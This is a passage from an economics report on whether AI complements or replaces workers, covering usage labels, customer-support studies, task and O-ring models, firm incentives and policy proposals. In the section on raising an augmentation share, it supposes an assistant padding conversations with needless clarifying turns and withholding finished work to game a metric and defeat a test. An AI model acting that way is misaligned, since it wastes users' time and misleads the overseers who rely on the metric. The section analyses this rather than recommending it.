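| 22–25 | −9.8% | +1.6% |
| 26–30 | −3.6% | +1.0% |
| 41–49 | −0.8% | +2.4% |
| 50 and over | −0.6% | +1.5% |

The two automation figures for workers under 31 are clearly different from zero, as is the augmentation figure for workers in their forties. The evidence for the oldest group's gain is weaker. With later Index data, the automation figure for the youngest workers was −8.4 percent. Their augmentation figure was −1.0 percent, which could be due to chance. The automation label therefore predicts weaker employment for young workers, but the augmentation label doesn't predict stronger employment for them.

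The label may also partly reflect the kind of work an occupation involves. General maintenance workers are among the study's examples of both low automation and high augmentation. A chatbot can't repair a boiler, so it can do little more than give advice about one. Employment in such occupations may have held up because AI couldn't do the work, whether or not it helped workers. The Index also doesn't identify users' occupations. In Anthropic's survey of Claude users, managers made up 23 percent of respondents, but management tasks accounted for only 4 percent of sessions.

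In the August 2026 revision, Brynjolfsson and colleagues renamed augmentation "complementary usage" because complementarity is the relationship they want to study. But the labels are still Claude's judgments about conversations, so the new name assumes the connection the study is supposed to test. The researchers acknowledge that these measures only partly capture new kinds of work, which they consider the strongest form of complementarity.

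Other events could also explain the gap between exposed and less exposed occupations. The study compares employment growth for workers aged 22 to 25 in the most and least exposed fifths, with different controls:

| Controlling for | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 |
| Remote work | −15.2 |
| Share of college graduates | −9.1 |
| All three | −8.0 |

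Interest rates explain almost none of the gap, and leaving out computer occupations hardly changes it. Controlling for education shrinks it the most. Pandemic schooling or some other shock may have hurt young graduates, but AI could also be the cause, since language models are good at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach. With all three controls, the remaining gap could be due to chance.

The exposed occupations also boomed early in the pandemic. Their relative position rose by about 13 points and has since fallen by about 30, so a return to normal would explain less than half of the decline. For 2022 to 2024, a large Census survey shows a gap of 2 points, compared with 13 in the ADP data, though the two sources agree closely for professional, information and financial services. In estimates that compare workers within the same firm, the decline for the most exposed fifth shrank from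 about 11 percent in the 2025 version to 5 percent with the same method and newer data, and is no longer statistically significant. Brynjolfsson and colleagues present their results as early indicators, not proof that AI caused the decline.

### When the label and labor demand disagree

Even if automation lowers employment on average, a single conversation labeled as automation can complement the worker. A lawyer who has Claude reformat the citations in a brief adds to the automation share, but if the lawyer spends the saved hour advising a client, delegating the chore has made the lawyer's time more valuable.

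For a June 2026 report, Anthropic linked survey answers from about 9,700 people to samples of their Claude sessions. People who delegated more were more likely to say that AI had made their skills more valuable, and they were more optimistic about their pay and job security. These are opinions, though, and people already enthusiastic about AI may delegate more.

In the reverse case, a senior analyst who used to have a junior colleague check database queries now asks Claude. This counts as augmentation because it is validation, even if the firm doesn't fill the junior position when the colleague leaves. The loss of a job this way is easy to overlook. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) reports that people interviewed at 58 companies that use Claude described few layoffs but reduced hiring.

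AI can complement some workers and reduce demand for others in the same firm. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 the company's interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour its employees worked. Employees produced more code, closed more sales and processed more contracts per person. Their attention became the bottleneck, and hiring managers put more weight on judgment and autonomy. Meanwhile, junior positions made up a smaller share of technical hiring. Delegation apparently made some people's judgment more valuable and left fewer openings for beginners. Usage data can't show the drop in openings because it covers only the work conversations of people Anthropic hired.

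### What a team would do to raise the share

Suppose a company tells its chat team to raise the augmentation share from 50 to 60 percent. The team needs to convert one in ten conversations from automation to augmentation, and the easiest way is to add turns. The assistant could ask about the tone before drafting every email, or deliver an outline and wait for comments. Claude would probably classify many of these exchanges as task iteration, even if the final emails were the same. If there are a million conversations a day and each converted one takes an extra minute, users would lose about 1,700 hours a day.

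The team could also raise the chat share by changing which conversations it counts, without changing the conversations themselves. It could move customers to a separate agent product if they want to delegate whole tasks, or advertise to students, who ask for more explanations. Neither change would make anyone's work more valuable.

Improving a model might lower the share of conversations counted as augmentation. If the model gets an email right the first time, a conversation that used to take three rounds of revision becomes a single instruction, and a team with a target for that share could miss it because the product had improved.

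Penalizing every extra turn would also be a mistake. Anthropic found that people who had used Claude for at least six months iterated more, delegated less and had more successful conversations, even on the same tasks. Some of those turns presumably add something that Claude lacks, such as knowledge of the client. The company could find out which ones do by rerunning a sample of conversations without the user's later messages and comparing the results. An assistant that refuses to finish without a reply could defeat this test, just as it could defeat the approval script in a centaur evaluation.

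### Metrics based on what workers want

Another approach is to ask workers which tasks they want to hand over. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao et al., 2025) introduced the five-level Human Agency Scale, on which workers choose how much human involvement they want for tasks in their own occupation. At the lowest level, AI does the task entirely on its own, at the middle level the worker and AI are equal partners, and at the highest the task depends on human involvement throughout. A developer could then measure how far a product departs from workers' preferences, and delegating a task would count as a success if workers wanted to be rid of it.

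Many people want both kinds of AI use. In Anthropic's survey, over half of respondents hoped to work with AI on something meaningful or to keep a career that mattered, and just over half hoped AI would automate the tedious parts of their jobs. But these wishes don't determine wages, because customers may no longer pay a person to do a task that workers want to keep.

Employers would also have to decide how much performance to give up for the sake of these wishes. Collins, Mieczkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work*, studied this choice in two experiments with 800 people in total. Participants played managers who assigned projects to either a person or an AI. For each project, they saw the difference in expected accuracy, and how much more or less the person would enjoy the project than their usual work, on a scale from −100 to 100.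 Each participant made 63 decisions. The researchers fitted the model

probability of choosing the person = σ(b₀ + b₁ × accuracy difference + b₂ × enjoyment)

where accuracy difference is the person's accuracy minus the AI's, and σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The ratio b₁/b₂ is an exchange rate, the number of enjoyment points that make up for one point of accuracy. In the first experiment, with 200 people, it was about 3.5. If the AI was 10 points more accurate, the person had to enjoy the project by about 35 points more than their usual work to have an even chance of getting it. Participants gave more weight to sparing someone an unpleasant project than to giving someone a pleasant one.

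The second experiment, with 600 people, labeled each project as low, medium or high stakes. The last column follows from the exchange rate if b₀, any general preference for people or AI, is zero:

| Stakes | Enjoyment points per accuracy point | AI's lead beyond which maximum enjoyment is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 2.96 | 34 points |
| Medium | 4.03 | 25 points |
| High | 6.11 | 16 points |

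A firm could use such an exchange rate as a metric for how much accuracy it would give up for workers' enjoyment. Like a negative query cost for a classifier, it would keep some tasks with people even when the AI was more accurate. But as the AI's lead grew, even these managers would hand over the tasks people enjoyed most, starting with those where mistakes mattered most.

Collins and colleagues gave the same decisions to 21 language models, since firms may let AI assign work. Most models also gave weight to enjoyment, but they reacted more strongly to the stakes than people did. In high-stakes projects, 11 of them had an exchange rate above 20, so they almost always chose the more accurate worker.

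The human participants were Americans recruited online, and their decisions had no consequences for them. They also knew exactly how accurate each worker would be and how much the person would enjoy the project, which real managers rarely know. A manager whose bonus depends on the results might give up much less accuracy for an employee's enjoyment, or more if unhappy employees tend to quit.

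## Customer support and the task model: does a complement stay one?

Customer support is one of the few occupations with both an early study of an AI assistant and several years of employment data since. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 people who answered technical questions by chat for a large American software company. Most worked in the Philippines, and their customers were small businesses in the United States. A chat took about 40 minutes, much of it spent working out what was wrong.

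The assistant used a version of OpenAI's GPT-3. It read each chat as it happened and suggested replies and links to the company's technical documents. Only the worker saw the suggestions, which they could send, edit or ignore. On average, workers followed 38 percent of them.

The company introduced the assistant mainly in the fall and winter of 2020–21. Workers needed training first and places were limited, so colleagues on the same team got access in different months. The researchers could therefore compare changes in output between workers who had gotten access and those still waiting. Managers decided who went first, which makes this design weaker than a randomized trial, but a small randomized pilot gave similar results.

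Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that workers with the assistant resolved 15 percent more issues per hour, or about 2.3 instead of 2. Less skilled and less experienced workers resolved 30 percent more, and assisted workers with two months on the job did as well as unassisted workers with more than six months. The most skilled workers gained little speed, and the quality of their chats fell slightly.

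The training data probably explain much of this pattern. The developer trained the model on past chats labeled with their outcomes, and flagged those by the company's top performers so that the model would learn especially from them. The model therefore offered the experts' solutions both to novices and to the experts themselves. The experts followed the suggestions more over time, even though this slightly lowered the quality of their chats. Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that later models may be worse at new problems if the best workers contribute fewer solutions of their own.

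This assistant was a good complement by most measures developers might use. It left the decision to a person and produced uplift. During outages, people who had used it still did better than before they had it, which suggests they had learned something. Customers became more polite, and fewer new workers quit. It was expertise-leveling in the categories of Acemoglu and colleagues. But the researchers had no data on wages or the number of people the company hired. They noted that firms might respond by hiring more novices or by looking for AI that replaces labor altogether.

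Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in a randomized experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba, reported in *Generative AI in Action*. They studied workers who handle returns, refunds and shipping problems on the shopping platform Taobao. A random selection of these workers got an AI assistant that diagnosed the customer's problem and proposed a solution. Workers with the assistant were faster and received better ratings, but their customers were about as likely as before to come back with the same problem within three days. Weaker workers gained most. The fifth of workers with the best earlier ratings got lower ratings with the assistant, and more of their customers came back.

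Taobao's customers talk to a chatbot first and reach a human agent only if it can't solve their problem. Alibaba was therefore automating one part of its support while helping agents with the rest.

### Support jobs since the study

Salesforce, a business-software company, cut its support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000 in 2025, according to Computing's *Salesforce confirms 4,000 job cuts as AI takes over customer support*. AI was handling about half of customer conversations by then. At the old pace, half of the original number of conversations would have needed 4,500 people. The company kept about 5,000, which suggests that the total had grown or that the conversations left to people took longer. Fortune (2025) reported that Salesforce had stopped hiring support staff, software engineers and lawyers but was still hiring salespeople and "customer success" staff, who help customers adopt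 its AI.

Cuts on this scale are unusual. *AI's effect on customer service headcount* (Gibson, 2026) reports a survey by the research firm Gartner in which 21 percent of 275 customer-service leaders said their organization had reduced its staff because of AI. These organizations cut an average of 16.7 percent over 18 months, or about 3.5 percent when averaged over all the organizations surveyed, ignoring their size. Hiring freezes were more common, at 45 percent. Seven percent of leaders had rehired people after earlier cuts, and 11 percent planned to. Gartner's analysts blame companies that cut staff before AI had done what they expected it to do.

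Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* puts worldwide call-center employment 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak. Employment was lower than a year earlier in only eight of the 70 quarterly readings since 2009, and all eight were in the last two years. The decline began in high-income countries. In middle-income countries, call-center employment grew in step with other office work until ChatGPT came out. Since then, it has stalled or shrunk while other office work has kept growing.

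Other figures still show growth. Rogelberg (2026) reported in *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor* that overseas call-center employment was still rising. Sellers (2026) reported in *AI was supposed to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't* that the Philippine outsourcing industry had about 1.9 million workers at the end of 2025 and expected 1.96 million a year later. But the industry has cut its 2028 target from 2.5 million jobs to between 1.85 and 2.14 million, citing AI, changes in what buyers want and foreign competition. Sellers also cites a forecast by the analyst firm Cavell that the number of contact-center workers worldwide will grow from 15.3 million in 2025 to 16.8 million in 2029, and that automation will keep another 1.9 million jobs from being created.

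These figures conflict less than they seem to. The Philippine numbers include information technology and back-office work as well as call centers, and Cavell's are a forecast. Work can also move to cheaper countries while the world total falls. None of the sources separates AI from other causes, such as weak demand or companies reversing their pandemic hiring. The figures all point to slower growth or a modest decline, not the disappearance of support jobs that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, predicted in 2025. By May 2026, he said he was "delighted to be wrong" about how fast AI would displace jobs.

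### How much more support customers want

A worker who gets twice as much done may end up with more colleagues or fewer, depending on how much more customers buy. If competition passes the whole saving on to them, the price halves. With ε again standing for the responsiveness of demand to price, sales grow by a factor of 2^ε. Each sale needs half as much work, so employment changes by a factor of

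2^ε ÷ 2 = 2^(ε−1)

For other productivity gains, the 2 is replaced by the gain in question:

| ε | Output per worker up 15% | Output per worker doubled | Output per worker up tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 1.07 | 1.41 | 3.16 |

The 15 percent is the average gain in the support-center study, and at that size, the choice of ε changes employment by only 7 percent either way. The tenfold gain corresponds to a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that if AI automates 90 percent of a job, everyone will do the other 10 percent. Gans examines this remark in *The Last Ten Per Cent*. If people could fill their whole day with that tenth, they would each produce ten times as much. Employment would then either triple or fall by two-thirds, depending on ε, so the same assistant might eliminate few jobs in an early version and most of them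 in a later one.

The result also depends on how much of the saving the company passes on to customers. Suppose output per worker doubles but the price falls by only 29 percent because the company keeps the rest of the saving. With ε at 1.5, sales rise by 68 percent, so employment falls by 16 percent even though demand is elastic.

Demand for customer support probably doesn't rise much when support gets cheaper, at least at first, because people contact support when something has gone wrong. Companies could still use the savings to offer help at night, in more languages, or to customers who used to get only a web page. Demand may respond more to cost in other fields. Gans mentions lawyers, whose services many people might buy if they cost less, and bank tellers, whose work changed when cash machines spread and demand for banking grew.

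AI can also cost more than human workers. Gartner predicts that by 2030, resolving a customer's problem with generative AI will cost more than $3, which is more than many offshore workers cost for the same job today. The forecast is uncertain because these prices change quickly, but higher AI costs are one reason a company might keep people for tasks that AI can do.

### Whose expertise the AI takes over

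Demand affects how many people work in support, but pay also depends on how many people could do the job. As with Autor and Thompson's clerks, that number depends on whether automation removes the easy or the hard part of the work. The AI support assistant took over some of the hard part, finding the right answer, which should make it easier to qualify for the job and reduce what employers pay for experience.

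Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2023), in *The Turing Transformation*, argue that this can be good for most workers, even though the AI imitates a human skill. In their model, every product requires two tasks. Only skilled workers can do the first one well, but anyone can do the second. An example with invented numbers shows how it works:

- Each worker has two hours. A skilled worker spends one hour on each task and completes one case, worth $100.
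- Unskilled workers can't do the first task well enough, so they earn $60 elsewhere.
- An AI then does the first task for $40 a case. A worker can spend both hours on the second task, which would be enough for two cases, but coordinating with the AI wastes a quarter of the work. That leaves 1.5 cases, worth $150, minus $60 for the AI.

If employers compete for workers and pay them everything that remains, each worker now earns $90, skilled or not. Skilled workers, who used to earn $100, lose $10, and unskilled workers gain $30. With two unskilled workers for every skilled one, the three together earn $270 instead of $220. Agrawal and colleagues call this a Turing Transformation, in contrast to Brynjolfsson's Turing Trap.

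If every worker were skilled, nobody would gain from using this AI, since a worker produces $100 worth without it and only $90 worth with it. But the threat of using it could still help employers negotiate lower wages.

Brookings' *The Turing Transformation*, an earlier version of the paper, applies the model to the support-center study and divides the work into two tasks, identifying the right response and communicating it politely. The assistant would usually be called an augmenting tool because a person handled the chat, but Agrawal and colleagues class it as automation because it did what skilled workers already did. They conclude that developers shouldn't worry about the label and might do best to automate skills that earn unusually high incomes, so that more people can benefit from them. Acemoglu and colleagues, by contrast, would count the veterans' loss against the technology.

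Unskilled workers gain only if the second task still needs a person. A chatbot that both finds the answer and explains it politely takes over that task too, leaving none for the novice. This takeover of the second task is the main difference between systems that handle whole conversations and the assistant of 2020. It may also explain why *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* found an employment gap among young workers, even though beginners gained most from the assistant. Agrawal and colleagues leave open whether their examples will prove typical and whether the owners of AI will have enough market power to keep the gains.

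Tools that don't automate any tasks can also affect workers unevenly. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *Enhancing Worker Productivity Without Automating Tasks*, model AI that changes which tasks people can do with their existing skills. In their model, pay gaps depend on whether workers crowd into a few tasks, while productivity depends mostly on the tasks with too few workers. Better tools can therefore raise both productivity and inequality, or move them in opposite directions.

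### When one weak task spoils the rest

A support worker who finds the right fix but explains it badly hasn't solved the customer's problem. The economist Michael Kremer called this kind of work O-ring production, after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. In his model, the quality of each task is multiplied by the quality of the rest, so one weak task lowers the value of all the others.

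Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, apply this idea to a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among several tasks. When a machine takes over one task, the worker has more time for the rest and does them better. Gans gives the example of a manager who spends less time on scheduling and more on a difficult negotiation. Because of this effect, which Gans and Goldfarb call the focus mechanism, automating part of a job can raise the worker's income.

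A much simpler version of their model shows what happens as AI improves. A job has three tasks, and its output is the product of the quality of each task. A worker's quality on a task equals the share of the day spent on it, so spending the whole day on one task gives the maximum quality of 1. A machine does every task at quality m.

- Three tasks by hand: (1/3)³ = 0.037
- One task automated: m × (1/2)² = m/4
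- Two tasks automated: m × m × 1 = m²
- Three tasks automated: m³

With m at 0.5, automating one task raises output from 0.037 to 0.125, and automating a second raises it to 0.25. The second step adds more than the first because the worker can now concentrate on a single task. If each machine cost 0.1 in units of output, the first alone would lose money, but the two together would be profitable. Gans and Goldfarb find that firms may have to automate several tasks at once, even when the machines improve gradually. Someone forecasting automation one task at a time would miss cases where it is profitable only for several tasks together.

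Once two tasks are automated, the worker's contribution is the difference between keeping the worker and automating the third task too, or m² − m³:

| Machine quality m | Machines alone | Worker and machines | Worker adds | Gain over working by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.213 |
| 2/3 | 0.296 | 0.444 | 0.148 | 0.407 |
| 0.9 | 0.729 | 0.810 | 0.081 | 0.773 |
| 0.99 | 0.970 | 0.980 | 0.010 | 0.943 |

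While the machines are mediocre, improving them makes the worker more valuable, because the worker's perfect task multiplies two tasks that the machines now do better. The worker's contribution peaks at m = 2/3, then shrinks as the machine becomes almost as good as the worker at the third task. The same AI is first a complement to labor and then a substitute, though its developer has changed only its quality. If a worker costs 0.1, the firm keeps the worker at m = 0.5 and m = 2/3 but not at m = 0.9.

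A developer could easily test for uplift and team complementarity, but neither would show the turning point. Uplift, in the last column, keeps rising, and the pair has team complementarity in every row. At 0.99, the assistant would pass both tests even though the worker adds only 1 percent to output.

The result assumes that machines can do the third task at all. If only a person can do it, nothing gets produced without the worker, whose contribution is then the whole m², which keeps growing as the AI improves. Real jobs lie somewhere in between, and the worker's contribution can rise for a long time if AI improves slowly at the task that limits the rest. Gans accepts that wages become harder to predict once full automation is credible, because the worker may be contributing more while the firm has a better alternative to employing them.

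The focus mechanism also assumes that people spend the time they save on the same piece of work. At Alibaba, each person handled several chats at once. When top performers used the AI in a chat, they spent longer away from that chat and replied more slowly, and more customers came back within ten minutes. Ni and colleagues think the tool disrupted these workers' routine, though they can't prove it. In the American support center, people with the assistant also handled more chats per hour, partly by handling several at once. Managers decide whether saved time goes into better service or more customers, and the model's optimistic result holds only if it goes into better service.

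### When firms redraw the job

The jobs discussed so far lose some tasks but otherwise stay the same. Firms can also split a job, merge it with another or give its remaining tasks to a lower-paid worker. Gans gives the example of a radiologist who reads images and consults with other doctors, in a hospital where a separate technical team checks the quality of the software. If AI reads the images, the hospital could add the checking to the radiologist's job, or employ one person to consult and another to monitor the AI. These arrangements reward different skills, and researchers who assume the job stays the same would miss the choice between them.

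Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, models how tasks are divided into jobs. In the model, a job's wage depends on its most expert task. If diagnosing faults pays $20 an hour and reassuring customers pays $14, a person who does both costs $20 an hour even while reassuring someone. Splitting the job saves the difference, but the second worker has to reconstruct what the first one did. A machine with standardized interfaces tends to split the job it is used in, because anybody can pick up where it leaves off, while a machine that works well only with someone who knows the case tends to widen that person's job.

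AI can therefore change a job even when it automates none of its tasks. If it writes a good summary of a customer's history, handing the customer to a colleague is easier, and the company can split up work that it used to keep in one job. Protecting an existing job is not always enough either. Gans shows that doing so can preserve the most expert job and still eliminate the less expert one whose task the machine took over.

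*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) explains why such changes can be sudden. It divides work into steps. A step is augmented if a person checks the AI's result, and automated if the result goes straight into the next step. In its example, a data scientist has AI find the data, analyze them and draft a report. If the scientist checks only the report, the first two steps are automated and the third is augmented.

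How many results to check depends on how reliable the AI is. Suppose each check takes ten minutes, the AI gets each of three steps right with probability p, and it repeats failed work until it succeeds. Checking every step takes an average of 30/p minutes. Checking only the final result takes an average of 10/p³, because all three steps have to succeed in the same attempt.

| Success rate per step | Check every step | Check only the end |
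|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60 minutes | 80 minutes |
| 55% | 55 minutes | 60 minutes |
| 60% | 50 minutes | 46 minutes |
| 90% | 33 minutes | 14 minutes |

Two of the three steps switch from augmented to automated somewhere between 55 and 60 percent. A small improvement in the model is enough to cause this, without anyone deciding that people should stop doing those steps. Demirer and colleagues add that AI may take over a step that a person does better, because leaving it to the person would interrupt the chain and require another check.

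Demirer and colleagues distinguish a short run, in which jobs, skills and wages are fixed, from a long run, in which firms can change all of them. The support-center study covers the short run, since it measured people in the same job a few months after they got the tool. To test their theory, Demirer and colleagues combined Anthropic's usage data with a language model's estimates of the order of steps in each occupation. The steps that people give to AI tend to be next to each other, and AI performs fewer of the steps suited to it when they are scattered through a workflow. Both findings fit the theory, but they depend on the estimated order being right.

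In Gartner's survey, 71 percent of leaders were moving people into different roles within customer service, and more than half had hired specialists to support their AI. Both are more common than job cuts. These changes make it hard to tell from headcounts whether AI complements the people who were there before.

### Faster models and new tasks

How long AI remains a complement to workers depends partly on how fast it improves. METR tracks this with a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half of the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that horizons on its mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. They were about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

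A typical chat in the support-center study took 40 minutes, so length no longer keeps AI from handling one alone. But no company would accept support that fails half the time, and METR's tasks don't include an angry customer, a missing account record or a refund policy with exceptions. The horizon therefore can't be converted into the m or p of the examples. Its growth still shows how quickly the conditions for a design can change. At the current pace, horizons grow about tenfold in a year, and many companies need longer than that to reorganize a department.

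The main force in the other direction is new work for people. In the O-ring example, the worker added only 0.081 when the machines had reached 0.9. Suppose the company then offers a better service that needs a fourth task, such as tracing the faults behind thousands of complaints, on which machines reach only 0.5. If machines do the first three tasks and the worker concentrates on the fourth, output is 0.9³ = 0.729. If a machine does the fourth task too, output is half that, so the worker adds 0.36. The better the machines are at the old tasks, the more the worker adds by doing the new one, until machines catch up there too.

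Salesforce's customer success staff and the specialists in Gartner's survey may be early examples of such work. But the people who lost the old work don't necessarily get the new work. Revelio Labs followed former call-center workers in middle-income countries. Of those who moved to another role, only 10.8 percent went into technical support, customer success, or software and data, where median pay rose by 7 to 13 percent. Half went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money. AI could complement labor as a whole in these countries and still leave most of these workers worse off.

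### Holding a target fixed while the model improves

A developer can train an assistant to suggest replies instead of sending them, to pass certain cases to a person, or to explain its answers so that novices learn. These behaviors can survive many updates to the model. Even if they do, the value of the worker's time can change, because it also depends on how good the AI has become, how much customers buy, how many people can do the job and where the firm draws its boundaries. For example, if a support tool only suggests replies but its suggestions are nearly always right, the company can hire someone with less training to send them or let another program do it.

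The developer could try to maximize the worker's contribution directly. In the O-ring example, that contribution is m² − m³, which peaks at m = 2/3, so the developer would stop improving the system there. Worker and machines would then produce 0.444, compared with 0.81 when machines are at 0.9. Output would be 45 percent lower, a large loss for raising the worker's contribution from 0.081 to 0.148, and customers would bear part of it.

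A developer could sacrifice less output by improving the AI only at the tasks around the worker's. If machines reach 0.9 on two tasks but stay at 0.5 on the third, the worker and machines together still produce 0.81, which is 0.405 more than the machines would alone. No output is lost as long as the firm keeps the worker. However, the developer would have to know which task each customer leaves to people, and that changes whenever a firm reorganizes its jobs. The developer would also have to keep a general-purpose model from improving at that task while the model improves at similar ones.

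Even a developer who managed this would control only its own product. If another company sells machines that reach 0.9 on all three tasks, a firm can produce 0.729 without a worker. That is less than the 0.81 it produces with one, but the firm saves the worker's wage, so it makes more money without the worker if that wage is more than 0.081.

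## Whether firms and developers would hold to such a target

A tool that makes workers more valuable should also appeal to employers, because the same staff can produce more with it. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore ask why firms don't use more of these tools. It is uncertain, however, how little firms use them. Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge that there are no authoritative estimates and that their evidence is anecdotal, and they call their view of what firms adopt an "informal assessment". They also concede that pro-worker tools might be infeasible or less profitable than the alternatives, but they doubt that this fully explains why firms don't use more of them.

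### When the less productive tool pays better

Managers may automate to weaken their workers' bargaining position. A tool that makes staff more essential also strengthens their union, which managers may want to avoid if relations with it are hostile. Workers without a union also have bargaining power if they are hard to replace, for example because only they know how to make a profitable product. They then earn more than they could elsewhere. Economists call the excess a rent, and managers can shift it to shareholders by making these workers easier to replace.

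Suppose a worker could earn $40 an hour elsewhere. With a tool that builds on the worker's know-how, an hour of work produces $120. The worker and the firm split the $80 above the outside wage equally, so the worker earns $80 and the firm keeps $40. With an automating tool, an hour produces only $100, but anyone can do the job, so the firm pays just $40 and keeps $60. The firm therefore chooses the automating tool even though output is $20 lower.

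*Steering Technological Progress* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2020) derives the same result in a formal model. Acemoglu and colleagues cite as evidence a 2026 study by Acemoglu and Restrepo, which finds that firms direct automation toward tasks with high rents and that workers' earnings suffer. Acemoglu and colleagues are more tentative about unions and describe only what managers "may wish" to do.

Surveillance is another way to hold down pay, because a firm that can enforce effort has less need to motivate people with good wages. Acemoglu and colleagues describe a system that the call-center contractor Teleperformance uses in Colombia. It watches people through cameras in their homes, logs them as idle if they stop typing, and sends managers screenshots if they eat at their desks.

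Firms can also have a reason to automate that comes from their owners. Emmens, Hutschenreiter and colleagues (2026), in *From Shares to Machines*, studied companies that have investors in common and hire in the same area. When one company hires, it bids up wages for the others, which lowers the investors' total profit. If managers take this into account, one more worker costs the company

wage + wage increase × own workers + λ × wage increase × other company's workers

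λ is the weight that managers give to the other company's profits, and it grows with the overlap in ownership. Suppose two companies employ 100 and 200 people at $20 an hour, and one more hire raises everyone's wage by a cent. If the companies have no owners in common, λ is zero and the smaller company counts the cost of another hire as $21 an hour, which is the $20 wage plus $1 in raises for its existing workers. If λ is 0.5, it also counts half of the $2 in raises at the larger company, which brings the cost to $22. A machine that does the same work for $21.50 an hour is worth buying only in the second case.

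To test this, Emmens and colleagues used 53 mergers between institutional investors from 1990 to 2010, which gave some companies more owners in common. Among these companies, those that hired in the same areas became 22.7 percentage points more likely to patent an automation technology in a given year, compared with a sample average of 43.1 percent, and their employment grew more slowly. Those that hired in different areas showed no significant change in patenting or employment growth, which makes it less likely that the mergers affected automation in some other way.

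The study is only indirect evidence about AI because it covers companies that invented machines before generative AI existed, not companies that buy software today. An algorithm picked out the automation patents by their wording and misclassified more than a fifth of them in a test. Its categories are also broad, and the examples include an automatic taco machine.

### What developers have reason to build

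Developers have an incentive to build what these managers will pay for. Acemoglu and colleagues expect the market to correct some of this if pro-worker tools prove profitable. But the leading AI companies already have products and expertise geared to automation, and they may see a pro-worker tool as a threat to their main business. Start-ups that sell to these companies, or hope to be bought by them, face similar pressure. Workers may also resist tools that require them to learn new skills. Acemoglu and colleagues infer this path dependence from how the companies make money rather than measuring it.

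Acemoglu and colleagues also blame the pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". They suspect that this goal influences what researchers build and what funders support. An earlier book by Acemoglu and Johnson traces the goal's history, but nobody has shown how much less pro-worker AI exists because of it. The abstract of the NBER version says only that all these causes "may lead to underinvestment", while the Hamilton Project version says that they do.

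A company that expects AGI soon has a financial reason to avoid complementary tools, whatever its ideals. A tool that costs $10 million to develop and earns $4 million a year takes two and a half years to pay for itself, so a company that expects AI to make it obsolete in two years won't build it. In February 2026, Acemoglu and colleagues considered AGI distant, but that November METR reported rapid growth in time horizons, which gives developers more reason to expect short product lives.

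### The customer decides how to use the model

Even a developer that resisted these incentives would control only part of the outcome. Acemoglu and colleagues write that pro-worker AI "is not a fundamentally distinct technology" but a vision for how to use technology. Suppose a developer trains a model to draft replies for support workers. In the developer's own app, a worker reads each draft before sending it, but a customer with API access can write a short program that sends every draft without review. Both uses rely on the same model, trained with the same reward.

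Other trained behaviors are just as easy to get around. If a coding assistant stops early so that the programmer can make the next decision, another program can keep calling it until the code is finished. If an assistant asks clarifying questions, a second model can answer them.

Contracts can bind customers, which training can't do. Microsoft requires all customers of its AI services to follow a code of conduct, and its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* describes an internal standard with separate chapters for developers and deployers. A developer could require by contract that a person approve every reply. But a customer could comply by paying someone a low wage to click "approve" all day, which wouldn't make expertise more valuable. Customers who disliked the requirement could also switch to another developer or run an openly available model themselves.

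### Policies and what they would have to measure

Acemoglu and colleagues propose nine policies to change these incentives. Only some of them require anyone to determine which tools complement workers:

| Policy | Does anyone have to measure complementarity? |
|---|---|
| Equal taxes on labor, equipment and software | No |
| Public spending in health care and education | Yes, if payment depends on a tool's effect on expertise |
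| Research grants | Not to award them, but the research itself may |
| Prizes for the best tools | Yes, to pick the winners |
| AI experts in government | Not to hire them, but their advice may depend on it |
| Antitrust enforcement | No |
| Worker voice | No, workers judge for themselves |
| Protection of workers' expertise | No, but someone has to price each contribution |
| Looser occupational licensing | No |

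According to Acemoglu and colleagues, the US tax code taxes hiring much more heavily than investing in algorithms that automate work. Suppose an hour of work costs a firm $40 before tax and $50 after, while software that does the same work costs $43 before tax and $45 after. The firm buys the software even though it costs more before tax. With equal tax rates, the firm would keep the worker, and no official would have to judge how the software affects workers' expertise. However, equal rates wouldn't favor a tool that assists mechanics over one that replaces them, because both are software.

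In health care and education, the government already pays much of the cost. In 2023, public insurance covered $2.1 trillion of the $4.9 trillion that Americans spent on health care, and public money covered an estimated 92 percent of school spending. Acemoglu and colleagues point to a 2009 law that used payments and penalties to get hospitals to adopt electronic health records. The share of hospitals with them rose from about 10 percent to nearly 100 percent in less than a decade.

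But checking whether an AI tool has made nurses' expertise more valuable is much harder for an official than checking whether a hospital has electronic records. One of their proposals avoids this problem by using Medicare and Medicaid payment rules to support nurse practitioners who work with AI. Officials would only need to know who treated the patient and with what tools. This would be expertise-leveling, though, because nurse practitioners would take over work that doctors do now.

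Grants could pay for research on how to design AI that helps people make decisions without undermining their learning. The federal government spent close to $3 billion a year on AI research between 2022 and 2024. Researchers can measure uplift and team complementarity in such projects, but the effect on wages is harder to measure. Acemoglu and colleagues also suggest competitive prizes, like those of the US defense research agency DARPA, so that officials don't have to choose a design in advance. But a prize needs a score, which developers could game in the same ways as a centaur benchmark.

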